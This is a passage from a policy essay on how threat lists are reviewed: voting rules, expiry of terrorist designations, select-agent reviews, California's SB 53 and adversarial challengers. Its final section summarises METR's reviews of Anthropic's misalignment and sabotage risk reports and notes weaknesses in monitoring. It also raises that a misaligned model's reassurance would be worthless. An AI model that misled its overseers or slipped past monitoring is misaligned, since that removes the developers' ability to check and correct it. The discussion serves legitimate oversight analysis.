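When a committee keeps the list, its voting rule sets the default. Suppose 15 members are considering a removal, and each independently has a 5% chance of objecting. If removal needs consensus, it passes only if nobody objects, which has a probability of 0.95¹⁵, or 46%. Under reverse consensus, the removal fails only if all 15 object, which has a probability of 0.05¹⁵, or about 3 in 10²⁰. Reverse consensus gives the UN Ombudsperson's recommendations for removal most of their force.

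Objections aren't random. The state that proposed the name is much more likely to object to its removal than the others. If that state has an 80% chance of objecting and each of the others still has a 5% chance, removal by consensus passes only about 10% of the time, while the chance of removal under reverse consensus barely changes. But if all 15 governments follow one leader, who objects 5% of the time, removal passes 95% of the time under either rule. Reverse consensus therefore prevents a single state from blocking removal, but helps much less when the whole committee acts together.

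Since 1995, the World Trade Organization has adopted rulings in trade disputes by reverse consensus, which means a ruling is adopted unless every member agrees to reject it. The losing country can no longer block a ruling alone, as it could under the older system. Rejection would now require the winner's agreement, and it has never happened. But appointing appeal judges still took ordinary consensus, and the United States blocked appointments until, in December 2019, the appeals body had too few judges to hear a case. Anyone designing a reverse-consensus rule for a threat list should therefore check what happens when the reviewer's post falls vacant.

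Consensus can also work against the designator. If an entry expires unless every member agrees to renew it, any one member can end it by refusing. All 27 European Union governments must agree every six months to renew the EU's sanctions over the war in Ukraine. If each government independently had a 5% chance of refusing, renewal would pass only about a quarter of the time. The governments have kept renewing because they can put pressure on a holdout, but the holdout can also ask for something in return. In March 2025 Hungary delayed the renewal until the others agreed to drop several names. In December 2025 the EU moved its freeze on Russian central bank assets to a legal basis that doesn't require a vote every six months.

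### How much a review removes

The removal-rate model applies to reviews as well as petitions. Suppose again that a designator adds 20 wrong entries a year, and that every five years it reviews the whole list and removes half of the wrong entries. In the long run, the list has 200 wrong entries just before each review and 100 just after. The average is 150, and dividing by the 20 added each year shows that a wrong entry stays on the list for an average of 7.5 years.

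If the review strikes only 5% of the wrong entries, their number varies between 1,900 and 2,000. In general, if a review every T years strikes a share q of the wrong entries, their average number is 20T/q − 10T.

| Arrangement (illustrative) | Average stock of wrong entries | Mean life |
|---|---|---|
| Review every 5 years, strikes half | 150 | 7.5 years |
| Review every 2 years, strikes half | 60 | 3 years |
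| Review every 5 years, strikes 5% | 1,950 | 97.5 years |
| Review every 2 years, strikes 5% | 780 | 39 years |
| Petitions only, 3.5% removed a year | 571 | 29 years |

So a weak review every five years is much worse than the modest right to petition shown in the last row, and a weak review every two years is still worse. A review every five years has to strike about 16% of the wrong entries each time to match those petitions. The same arithmetic applies to expiry, with q as the share of wrong entries the designator declines to renew.

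The table also overstates how well weak reviews work, because it treats each review as independent of the last. An official who renewed an entry on little evidence will probably renew it again on the same evidence.

### The American list, before and after 2004

The United States has tried expiry and review on the same list. A 1996 law allowed the Secretary of State to designate foreign terrorist organizations and made it a crime to give them money or other material support. A designation lasted two years. The U.S. State Department's *Foreign Terrorist Organizations* (1999) explained that a group would come off the list if the Secretary did nothing.

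*State Department Identifies 28 Foreign Terrorist Groups* (U.S. State Department, 2001) gives the counts for the first two renewal rounds. *U.S. Redesignates 25 Foreign Terrorist Organizations* (U.S. State Department, 2003) covers the third round, which the Department announced one day before the designations would have lapsed.

| Round | Due to expire | Renewed | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1999 | 30 | 27 | 3 |
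| October 2001 | 28 | 26 | 2 |
| October 2003 | 25 | 25 | 0 |

In 1999 the Department dropped the Khmer Rouge because it no longer existed as a viable terrorist organization, and two other groups mainly because they had been inactive for two years. Those decisions look like real reconsideration, but its decisions in 2003 look less so. That year the Department renewed the designations of 17 November, which Greek police had broken up in the summer of 2002, and the Abu Nidal Organization, whose founder had died in August 2002. The Department had already given a reason for keeping such groups listed when it said in 1999 that dormant groups often go on raising funds and planning.

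Officials found the renewals burdensome. The House Committee on International Relations' *Designation of Foreign Terrorist Organizations Reform Act* (2004) records a subcommittee meeting that March at which the chairman, Elton Gallegly, explained that 29 of the 36 designations had come up for renewal the year before, which had taken several agencies thousands of hours. Each file went through at least 20 steps, including clearance by ten offices in the State Department alone, and most of the groups had never disputed their listing. Brad Sherman, the senior Democrat, said everyone knew that Hamas would still be a terrorist organization in two years. He added that the work kept staff from listing new groups such as Ansar al-Islam, which the Department listed five days later. Nobody at the 13-minute meeting spoke for keeping expiry.

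The bill would have required a review every four years, but the law that Congress passed that December made it five. According to the U.S. State Department (2005), a group may petition for removal two years after its designation, with evidence that circumstances have changed enough to justify it. If a designation goes five years without a review, the Secretary must conduct one. Courts cannot review the outcome if nobody petitioned for the review (U.S. Congress, *2020 US Code*, 2020).

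The change therefore did more than lengthen the interval. Under expiry, the Secretary had to find that a group still met the criteria. Now the Secretary can keep a group listed by finding that nothing important has changed since the last decision. If that decision was wrong, an accurate finding of no change can keep a mistaken listing in place. The U.S. State Department's *Review of the Designation of Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine* (2015) concluded that the circumstances behind a 2009 decision to keep the group had not changed enough to warrant removal. Eight days later, the U.S. State Department's *Review of the Designation of al Qaida* (2015) reached the same conclusion in the same words. Lawyers often reuse standard wording, so this doesn't prove that nobody read the files, but outsiders can't tell from the notices whether anyone did.

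The Congressional Research Service's *The Foreign Terrorist Organization (FTO) List* (2025) lists the date of every removal. Two groups were removed in October 2001 and none after that until May 2009, a period that covers three years under expiry and more than four under the new system. Another 16 removals followed from May 2009 to July 2025. By a rough count from the report's tables, the government removed about 2% of listed groups a year under expiry and a little over 1% a year afterward.

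It would be a mistake to credit expiry with the whole difference. The attacks of September 11, 2001, probably made any removal harder, whatever the rule. The original 30 groups may also have included some easy cases. On the other side, several of the 16 later removals owe little to scheduled review. A court deadline got the People's Mojahedin off the list, and a new administration removed Yemen's Houthis in February 2021, four weeks after the old one had added them. (They went back on in 2025.)

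The five-year review has led to the removal of some defunct groups. In May 2022, after a round of reviews, the State Department removed five groups believed to be defunct and kept al-Qaida, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. removes five groups from terrorist blacklist but keeps Al Qaeda* (2022). One of the five was the Basque group ETA, which had announced its dissolution four years earlier. The Soufan Center, a security research group, noted that the Department also removed six dead individuals from a sanctions list at the same time. It thinks that removing defunct groups keeps sanctions useful, but that governments find this hard when a group has killed many people. The Department did not remove 17 November until 2015 or the Abu Nidal Organization until 2017, over a decade after each had ceased to be a fighting force.

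Gallegly's complaint about cost would be stronger today. The list had 81 groups in September 2025, so two-year terms would mean about 40 renewals a year, compared with about 16 reviews a year under a five-year cycle.

### Britain stops looking

British governments used to review every banned group once a year, though no statute set the interval. The tribunal that ruled for the People's Mojahedin in 2007 called the practice "a proper reflection of the Secretary of State's statutory duty".

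The reviews found wrong entries. Some of the 63 organizations banned at the end of 2012 did not meet the legal test, according to the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation's *Report on the Terrorism Acts in 2012* (2013). David Anderson, the barrister who then held that post, persuaded the Home Secretary to set a timetable for lifting the bans on up to 14 groups, or about a fifth of the list, in early 2014. This is a rare official estimate of how many entries on a terrorist list may be out of date, and the government had no interest in exaggerating it.

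None of the 14 groups came off the list. The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation (2014) reported that ministers had abandoned the plan and, in February 2014, ended annual review without announcing it. After that, the Home Secretary would consider lifting a ban only if someone applied. Officials stopped collecting evidence on whether banned groups were still involved in terrorism, which saved ministers "the embarrassment" of keeping bans that failed the test. Until then, no ban had been lifted except through the tribunal.

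In the model's terms, Britain had an annual review that removed nothing. Ministers could have acted on what they learned, but a ban stayed in place unless a minister proposed lifting it and took the blame. If the bans had expired, a minister who wanted to keep them would have had to sign a statement that each of the 14 groups still met the test.

Police Professional's *No review process for proscribed organisations* reports that Anderson, by then in the House of Lords, later called the lack of any review an "affront to the rule of law". He gave the example of Cumann na mBan, an Irish republican women's group that was still banned even though the president of Ireland had recently attended its centenary celebrations.

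The government can still review a ban when it wants to. In October 2025 it lifted its ban on Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham, the armed group Syria's president had led, after an interdepartmental group found that treating it as an alias of al-Qaida was no longer accurate and that lifting the ban served the national interest. That left 83 organizations banned, according to the government's statement (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The next month an independent commission under Sir Declan Morgan, a former chief justice of Northern Ireland, proposed that bans lapse after five years unless renewed, according to The Independent. Its report, Choudhury's *Report of the Independent Commission on UK Counter-Terrorism Law, Policy and Practice*, makes 113 recommendations after three years of work.

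### Renewal as a habit

Frequent review doesn't prevent routine renewal. The EU has to review its own terrorist list at least every six months. It listed the Tamil Tigers, a separatist army in Sri Lanka, in 2006, and kept renewing the listing after the Sri Lankan army destroyed them as a fighting force in 2009. In 2017, eight years after the war ended, the European Court of Justice upheld the annulment of several of those renewals. It ruled that after enough time, the original national decision against a group can't justify keeping it on the list without more recent evidence that the risk persists. The ruling made the reviews more demanding, but the governments kept the Tigers on the list with new reasons.

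Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a US national emergency expires on its anniversary unless the president renews it by notifying Congress and the public. Many sanctions programs depend on such declarations. President Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, and presidents went on renewing it for more than four decades. The Act also tells Congress to consider every six months whether to end each emergency, but Congress ignored that duty for most of the Act's history. Presidents have ended some emergencies, including the one over Burma in 2016, so renewal isn't quite automatic. Most renewals will still go through, because renewing an emergency takes only a one-page notice, while ending it takes a change of foreign policy.

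Scholars disagree about whether sunset clauses, which set expiry dates for statutes, lead to real reconsideration. Jacob Gersen argued in a 2007 article on temporary legislation that they let lawmakers act quickly under uncertainty and decide again once they know more. Emily Berman, writing in 2013 about American counterterrorism laws, was much more skeptical that the clauses had led to the careful review their supporters promised.

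Many examples support Berman's view. The British Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism Act in two days in November 1974 as a six-month measure, then renewed or re-enacted temporary versions until it passed a permanent law in 2000. The 2004 American statute that ended the expiry of terrorist group designations also put an expiry date on its own changes to the crime of supporting those groups. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Material Support of Terrorists and Foreign Terrorist Organizations*, Congress extended those changes twice, to February and then March 2006, before making them permanent.

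Gersen's side has at least one good case. Congress had already renewed the power behind the bulk collection of Americans' phone records several times before Edward Snowden revealed the program in 2013. When the power was due to expire again in June 2015, Congress let it lapse briefly and then passed a law that ended bulk collection by the government. Lawmakers had faced expiry dates before, but this time they knew what they were being asked to renew. An expiry date seems to work best when somebody outside the designator's office has new information and can use the deadline to make people deal with it.

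### The biennial review that took almost five years

Since 2002, American law has required officials to review and republish the list of select agents every two years. These are pathogens and toxins that laboratories may handle only under strict security rules. *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002* (2024), a final rule from the Department of Agriculture's animal and plant health service (APHIS), completed the latest review. In March 2020, APHIS asked for comments on removing seven agents. It proposed removing five of them in January 2024 and did so in the final rule, which was published that December and took effect on January 16, 2025. APHIS says it began the review within two years of finishing the previous one, which is a loose reading of the two-year requirement.

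The five are the African horse sickness virus, an organism that attacks maize and sugarcane, and three species of *Brucella*, which cause a livestock disease that people can catch. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List* (2024), the review also tightened the list by moving Nipah virus up to Tier 1, the most strictly controlled group, and a proposal to move botulinum-producing bacteria out of Tier 1 failed after public comment.

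Unlike the State Department, APHIS published its reasons. One commenter wanted to keep horse sickness on the list because it kills many horses, American insects can carry it, and the United States has no approved vaccine. APHIS replied that the question was whether anyone would be likely to use the virus as a weapon. It said the virus would be hard to disseminate because it spreads only through insects, and that vaccines were available abroad.

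The *Brucella* case shows that listing an agent can hinder the research needed to justify removing it. One commenter wanted to wait for a better vaccine before removing *Brucella abortus*. Others wrote that the security rules were preventing vaccine research, and APHIS agreed that the burden on researchers was real. It could take that burden into account because Congress changed the criterion in 2018. Officials must now consider whether listing an agent would harm research on the disease, and whether that harm would substantially outweigh the risk of leaving the agent off. APHIS (2024) expects the removals to help research on vaccines and diagnostic tests. Few bodies that designate threats have to consider how a listing harms knowledge of the threat, and this factor would be easy to add to the criteria for DNA screening.

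*Brucella* researchers lost several years to the delay. But if the whole list had expired at the end of the two years, anthrax and Ebola would have become unregulated too.

### California's duty to recommend

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced AI models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties.

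California legislators knew that the numerical thresholds in SB 53 would become outdated. The California frontier policy report had warned that thresholds must be easy to update "to avoid ossification", as quoted in the law firm BCLP's *From Veto to Victory*. Yet the means of updating them got weaker with each version of the legislation. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a state agency to issue regulations every year to update the definition of a covered model, according to the California Legislature's summary of the bill. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the removal of that power among several changes meant to address opponents' concerns.

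The state's Department of Technology still has to advise the Legislature on changes to three definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. These definitions determine what counts as a frontier model, who counts as its developer, and which developers are large enough for the heaviest duties. The Legislature doesn't have to respond, and the definitions stay as they are if it does nothing.

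BCLP is too optimistic in writing that the yearly assessment keeps the regulation current. If the Department has an 80% chance of recommending a needed change in any year, and the Legislature then has a 25% chance of passing it, the chance of a change is 20% a year. An outdated definition would then last five years on average, which is longer than the time since ChatGPT's release. An official who could act alone, with the same 80% chance each year, would take about 15 months on average.

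There were decent reasons to take the power away from the Attorney General. That office enforces the law, and letting it also decide whom the law covers gives it a lot of power over a small number of companies. Elected legislators also have a better claim to set a criterion. A middle course would let the Department's recommendation take effect after, say, six months unless the Legislature voted it down, a milder form of reverse consensus.

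The assessment criteria also favor the current kind of definition, which is based on a count of operations. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the Department to consider whether developers can know before training if the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. A count of operations does well on the first two criteria and passably on the third. A test of what the finished model can do fails the first, though it may be closer to what makes a model dangerous. The Department must also align with any federal definition, as far as that fits the law's purposes.

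The California Department of Technology accepted comments on all three definitions from any interested person until June 1, 2026. An academic or a rival company could therefore dispute the criterion itself, which most threat lists don't allow. The Department doesn't have to answer the comments. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, the state's register, showed no first report filed as of August 2026, more than four months before the deadline.

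### Gaps in protection

The obvious objection to expiry is that entries for real threats will lapse too. Suppose a list has 1,000 correct entries with two-year terms, and 1% of renewals fail because of an oversight or a political quarrel. The list then loses five correct entries a year on average. Five-year terms would reduce that to two.

This has happened to a whole program. From 2007 the American government required plants holding certain dangerous chemicals to guard them against terrorists, under a law with an expiry date. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it. Senator Rand Paul blocked the Senate's attempt to do the same by unanimous consent, and the program lapsed on July 28, though hardly anyone had decided that the threat was over. Inspectors lost the power to enter the plants, and the government could no longer check workers there against its terrorist watchlist. Two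 years later Congress still hadn't restored the program.

An accidental lapse is much more likely when everything expires on one day and renewal needs near-unanimity. Staggered dates limit the effect of a single failure, and letting an accountable official or a simple majority renew prevents a lone objector from blocking renewal. The law can also allow an office that has fallen behind one short extension, with published reasons, but it should not allow more, or extensions will become routine. When the phone-records power lapsed again in March 2020, investigations that had already begun could continue under the old rules, which made the gap less abrupt.

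Expiry, like a burden of proof that rises with time, suits listings of people and organizations better than listings of pathogens. Compulsory review with a penalty for lateness is safer for pathogens, because an accidental gap in their control could be disastrous. Expiry is riskiest for a criterion, because everything listed under it would lapse at once. It would also give the drafting agency the take-it-or-leave-it advantage in Romer and Rosenthal's model, because rejecting the agency's draft would leave no definition at all. When a criterion expires, a narrower version that the legislature has already approved should therefore take its place.

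As Sherman argued about Hamas, it is wasteful to spend hundreds of hours proving what everyone knows. A simpler rule would let the designator renew an entry by citing one piece of solid evidence from after the last decision. That would take an afternoon for Hamas, but it might have been impossible for 17 November after its breakup, and the entry would have lapsed unless the Secretary made a full case for it. The rule's weakness is that the office looking for new evidence is usually the one that made the listing. If it wants to renew, it may accept a vague intelligence report that a skeptic would have rejected.

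## Mandatory adversarial review: giving someone the duty to argue the other side

An official who renews a listing based on a vague intelligence report seldom has to defend the decision against anyone. Adversarial review gives someone the duty to argue against the designating official. It matters most where only that official is heard, usually because the evidence is kept secret from the listed person.

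A secret American court decides whether the government may wiretap suspected spies and terrorists, and it normally hears only from the government. In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general reported 17 significant errors or omissions in four applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. Judges had approved all four. The inspector general then compared 25 other applications with the FBI's supporting files and found apparent mistakes or unsupported statements in every one. Government lawyers later judged very few of the errors important, but nobody at the original hearings had the job of looking for them.

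Governments, and more recently AI companies, have brought in several kinds of challengers, who differ in what information they can see, whom they serve and what they can force others to do.

| Challenger | What they see | Whom they serve | What they can force |
|---|---|---|---|
| British or Canadian special advocate | The secret evidence in one case | The person shut out of the hearing | A judge's ruling |
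| Outside advocate in the US surveillance court | What the judges consider relevant | The court | Nothing directly |
| UK Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation | Secret files across the whole system | Parliament and the public | Publication of a report |
| Israeli devil's-advocate unit | Military intelligence's own material | Commanders and ministers | Nothing |
| METR, reviewing Anthropic in October 2026 | The company's internal risk report | The public | Nothing, and the company could block publication |

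### Special advocates

Britain created special advocates in 1997, a year after the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Karamjit Singh Chahal, a Sikh activist the government wanted to deport as a security threat, had no effective way to contest the secret case against him. UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice Review* (2021) explains that the government can now rely on evidence the other side never sees, and that a special advocate is there to reduce the unfairness. The procedure has spread from deportation to bans on organizations and, since the Justice and Security Act 2013, to ordinary civil claims.

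The special advocate, a barrister with a security clearance, first meets the excluded person and hears his account. Then the government hands over the secret evidence. After that, the advocate can't discuss the case with the excluded person without the court's permission, and the government may object to what the advocate wants to tell him. The advocate argues that some of the evidence is safe to disclose, then cross-examines officials about the rest in a closed hearing.

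Suppose the secret file places a man in an Istanbul café on March 3, when he was in a Birmingham hospital. He could prove it, but the advocate can't ask him where he was that day, because the question might expose the informant. The advocate can only look for weaknesses in the file, which sometimes works. In 2006 an advocate who happened to be acting in two separate cases noticed that the government had given inconsistent accounts of the same false passport. If the cases had had different advocates, probably nobody would have caught it.

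The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, eased the problem in 2009. It ruled that terrorism suspects whose movements were restricted by control orders must be told enough about the allegations to give their advocates effective instructions. The government dropped some of the orders rather than disclose more.

Canada adopted special advocates in 2008, after its Supreme Court struck down the old procedure for security certificates, which label a non-citizen a threat so that the government can detain and deport him. Ministers then signed new certificates against five men. One certificate collapsed in 2009 when the government withdrew evidence rather than disclose it. Judges found the certificates against Hassan Almrei and Mahmoud Jaballah unreasonable, in 2009 and 2016, although judges had upheld earlier certificates against both men without special advocates. Judges upheld the other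 two new certificates. Five cases are too few for a success rate, and the evidence had also aged, but the advocates probably made some difference.

The ban on talking to the excluded person may also be stricter than it needs to be. Canada's Supreme Court pointed to an older procedure used by the committee that reviewed the country's intelligence service. The committee's lawyers could see the secret file and still question the person, taking care not to reveal what was in it. A careful lawyer could ask the man in the example about his whole spring and hear about the hospital. But one careless question could get an informant killed, so a judge would probably want to approve the questions.

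British advocates also complain that they lack support and in practice can't call expert witnesses. Thirty-three of them, who together had experience of every case under the 2013 Act, made these complaints in a joint submission described in UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2021). They sent it to Sir Duncan Ouseley, a retired judge conducting the review the Act required. According to his *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022), that review was due as soon as reasonably practicable after the Act's first five years, which ended in June 2018. The report came out in November 2022, and the government did not reply for eighteen months.

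In April 2024, 25 special advocates, 16 of them senior barristers, told the attorney general that they would take no new appointments until the government dealt with the system's defects, according to the Law Gazette. UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2024) reports that they made up most of the practising special advocates in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. The government answered on May 29, the day before Parliament dissolved for an election. In *The Government response to the independent report*, a minister praised Ouseley's report as thorough and defended the procedure as a proper balance. *Washed-up* (McCullough, 2024), written by a leading special advocate, calls the response underwhelming. The Act had required a review but set no deadline for a reply, and the advocates' refusal may have done more than the report to produce one.

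### Outside advocates in the surveillance court

Congress gave the American surveillance court a partial remedy in 2015. A judge who faces a new or significant legal question must now appoint an outside advocate, unless the judge finds that inappropriate. The advocate has no client and can't appeal.

These advocates have sometimes won. In 2018, after outside advocates argued against the government, a judge ruled that the FBI's procedures for searching intercepted messages for information about Americans were inadequate. The next year, an appeals court upheld the part of the ruling about record-keeping, and the FBI changed its rules. The decision affected every later search, so winning one argument about a rule did more than winning many about individual targets could have.

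But the Page applications depended on facts, and no judge appointed an advocate to challenge them. Appointing one for every application would be expensive and would slow urgent wiretaps. Having advocates check a random sample shortly after approval would cost much less. It would also give FBI agents a reason to be careful with every application, since they wouldn't know which ones would be checked.

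### The Independent Reviewer

Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation sees secret material about the whole system and reports on it to Parliament, but has no duty to oppose anyone. Lord Carlile, who held the post from 2001 to 2011, supported the government's 2008 plan to hold terrorism suspects for up to 42 days without charge, which the House of Lords defeated. Critics thought he was too close to ministers, but a reviewer who sometimes agrees with the government is more believable when he disagrees with it.

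Giving a reviewer access to secret files has limits when no one has the duty to argue the other side. In 2012 the government wanted to extend secret evidence to civil claims and showed the reviewer, David Anderson, files that it said proved the need. In a report published by the House of Lords, members of both houses of Parliament were disappointed that the Home Secretary had refused to let some special advocates see the same files, and they remained unpersuaded that the government had proved its case. Anderson could judge whether the files supported the government, but no one working alongside him had the job of finding another way to try those cases.

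He also couldn't force ministers to lift the bans he had found to be outdated, but the public could at least learn from his reports that ministers had kept them.

### Israel's devil's-advocate unit

In 1973 Israeli analysts were convinced that Egypt wouldn't attack until it had aircraft able to strike Israel's air bases. Egypt and Syria attacked that October. On the recommendation of the Agranat Commission, which investigated the failure, military intelligence set up a unit to argue against its own assessments. The unit is nicknamed Ipcha Mistabra, Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is more likely".

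Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of the research division in Israeli military intelligence, wrote in a 2007 paper that experienced officers whom other analysts respected staffed the unit, and that its memos went straight to the head of military intelligence and the main decision-makers. Bar (2024), however, writes in *7 October* that the unit had lost officers, that its commander held a lower rank than before, and that it "had lost its relevance" by October 2023. According to The Cipher Brief, it had shrunk to a handful of people.

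The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* reports, citing Israel's Channel 12, that the unit's head gave four warnings in the three weeks before Hamas attacked on October 7, 2023. Two were written and went to all the senior decision-makers in the army and the government. In them, the unit's head challenged the prevailing view of Hamas and said it could soon start a confrontation.

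A unit whose job is to argue the opposite will warn of war whenever everyone else expects calm, so the four warnings don't by themselves show that the unit worked and the commanders failed. Without a count of its earlier warnings that came to nothing, it is hard to know how much attention those four deserved. The recipients had the same difficulty, since they couldn't easily tell whether the unit's head was alarmed or just doing his job.

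People who were plainly alarmed didn't succeed either. Lawfare describes a young noncommissioned officer who wrote three warnings in six months about Hamas exercises that simulated raids on civilian and military targets. A paper from IDA, an American defense research institute, quotes an email that a sergeant known as V, perhaps the same person, sent to senior intelligence officers shortly before the attack, saying that the plan was no longer "only on paper". A lieutenant colonel had answered V's warnings with "It sounds imaginary to me." The sergeant had evidence and conviction but little rank. The unit's head could reach everyone, though he may have sounded as if he was playing a part. Nobody was required to give either of them a reasoned answer and have a third person check it.

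### Team B

A challenger can also make a threat judgment worse. In the mid-1970s a presidential advisory board complained that the CIA was underestimating the Soviet Union. In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then the agency's director, agreed to let outside panels prepare rival estimates from the same secret intelligence. Two panels studied technical questions about air defense and missile accuracy. The third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes and usually the one called "Team B," studied Soviet intentions. Its organizers chose mostly people who already thought the CIA too optimistic.

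The Team B panel concluded that Soviet leaders wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the real number was about 235. The panel also found no evidence that the Soviets could detect submarines by means other than sound, yet suggested that they might have deployed such a system anyway. Under this reasoning, a failure to find evidence of a threat could not reassure the panel.

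Its defenders fairly point out that the CIA had also made mistakes in the other direction. The agency had underestimated the growth of Soviet missile forces in the 1960s, and in 1976 it roughly doubled its estimate of the share of Soviet output that went to the military. Its official estimate that December took a darker view of Soviet aims than earlier estimates. But in 1983 the agency concluded that Soviet military spending had grown more slowly since 1976 than it had believed.

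Pipes's panel had good access and was independent of the CIA, so the usual safeguards were in place. The problem was how the organizers chose its members and the lack of an equally independent panel to argue that the CIA overstated the threat. A lone challenger should argue against the designator's bias, so if the designator tends to overstate threats, the challenger should argue that they are smaller. When nobody knows which way the designator leans, as was arguably true of the CIA in 1976, there should be two challengers, one arguing in each direction.

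### Experiments on dissent

Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis pooled laboratory experiments in which some participants received only an expert's recommendation before making a decision. Others also received either a critique of it (devil's advocacy) or a complete counter-plan built on opposite assumptions (dialectical inquiry). Devil's advocacy led to better decisions than the recommendation alone, but dialectical inquiry had no reliable advantage over it. This supports giving someone the job of finding flaws in a listing without requiring them to produce a rival theory of the threat. However, most of the experiments were about business problems, and the participants weren't risking their careers by agreeing with the critic.

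In 2001, Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers tested whether it matters that a devil's advocate is only playing a role. They compared a sincere dissenter with three versions of an assigned devil's advocate, which differed in what the rest of the group knew about the advocate's own opinion. The sincere dissenter stimulated more and better thinking than any of the three. In a companion study that year, Nemeth and other colleagues found that a devil's advocate led people to think of more support for what they already believed.

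A calculation suggests why listeners might discount an assigned critic. Suppose a designator is wrong in 20% of cases, and a sincere dissenter objects to 60% of the wrong decisions and 10% of the right ones. Out of 100 decisions, the dissenter objects to 12 wrong ones and 8 right ones, so a decision that draws an objection has a 60% chance of being wrong. A devil's advocate objects to all 100, so the chance of error after an objection is still 20%, and only the arguments can change anyone's mind. Listeners who don't have time to study the arguments will reasonably ignore the objection.

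A designator could therefore let the challenger decline to object. Special advocates sometimes tell a court that they have no further points to make. A challenger who passes most entries will get more attention for the entries they do challenge. This works only if the challenger has no reason to please the designator, since a captured challenger would pass everything.

Researchers have begun to give the job to AI systems. Soohwan Lee and colleagues reported an experiment in 2025 with 48 people in twelve groups of four, each with three senior members and one junior. Every group made decisions with and without a chatbot that argued against the emerging view. With the chatbot, participants were more satisfied with the discussion and the outcome, and junior members in the minority gained most. However, a committee can be satisfied with a threat list that is inaccurate.

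In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues had people judge disputed claims about Covid-19 after hearing either one AI adviser argue for one side or two argue against each other. Judgments were about 10% more accurate overall with two advisers. The gain was about 15% for people with mainstream beliefs but under 5% for skeptics, who needed correcting more often.

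An earlier experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) is closer to a secret hearing. Two AI models with access to a story argued for different answers to a question about it, while the judge couldn't read the story. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. But each question had a known correct answer, and the judges could see which quotations from the story were genuine. A judge reviewing a file based on an anonymous informant has neither advantage. An AI challenger could still be useful for dull work, such as checking every statement in 25 wiretap applications against the supporting files.

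### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic publishes risk reports that assess whether its AI models could cause or contribute to a catastrophe. The company writes the thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them, so it designates threats from products it also sells. This gives it a commercial incentive to call the threat small, so a useful challenger would argue that the threat is larger.

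METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed these reports since its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which it saw redacted and unredacted drafts. Some later reviews were critical. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from AI automating research and development was very low. The reviews can also lead to changes before the final text is public. When METR (2026) reviewed a report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it assessed two successive versions and expected Anthropic to update the public one to match the second.

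*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 20, 2026) covers the risk that models pursue goals their developers didn't intend. Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from this as "low". The reviewers worked only from the company's internal report, without the wider access METR was about to get, and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after the company's comments.

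The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic's rating was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They had much less confidence in the company's safeguards, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Even a small increase in access changed what they believed, because examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

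The terms improved that month. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access close to an employee's, and said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) reports that six researchers got company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic gave up its veto but can still require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

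A review based on much fuller access followed on November 5. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. A missed crossing would matter even if no harm resulted, because a threshold gives early warning only if someone notices when a model crosses it.

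METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers are in roughly the position of a special advocate's client, because someone competent has seen the evidence on their behalf but can't tell them what is in it.

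Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can form their own views and judge the evaluators too. Otherwise a company could hire a friendly evaluator and few people would notice. Anthropic responds that some of the information would help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets. That is a good reason for some redactions, but a rival evaluator with the same access could check METR's reading of the hidden evidence without publishing it.

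According to its contents list, Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also has a section in which Claude reviews the misalignment assessment. An AI model may well find gaps in an argument, but its reassurance would be worth very little if it were misaligned, so only its criticisms can count for much.

It is unclear how much METR's reviews have changed Anthropic's judgments. The company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" between February and August, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). But its models had also become more capable, which might alone explain the higher rating.

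### When a challenge changes the result

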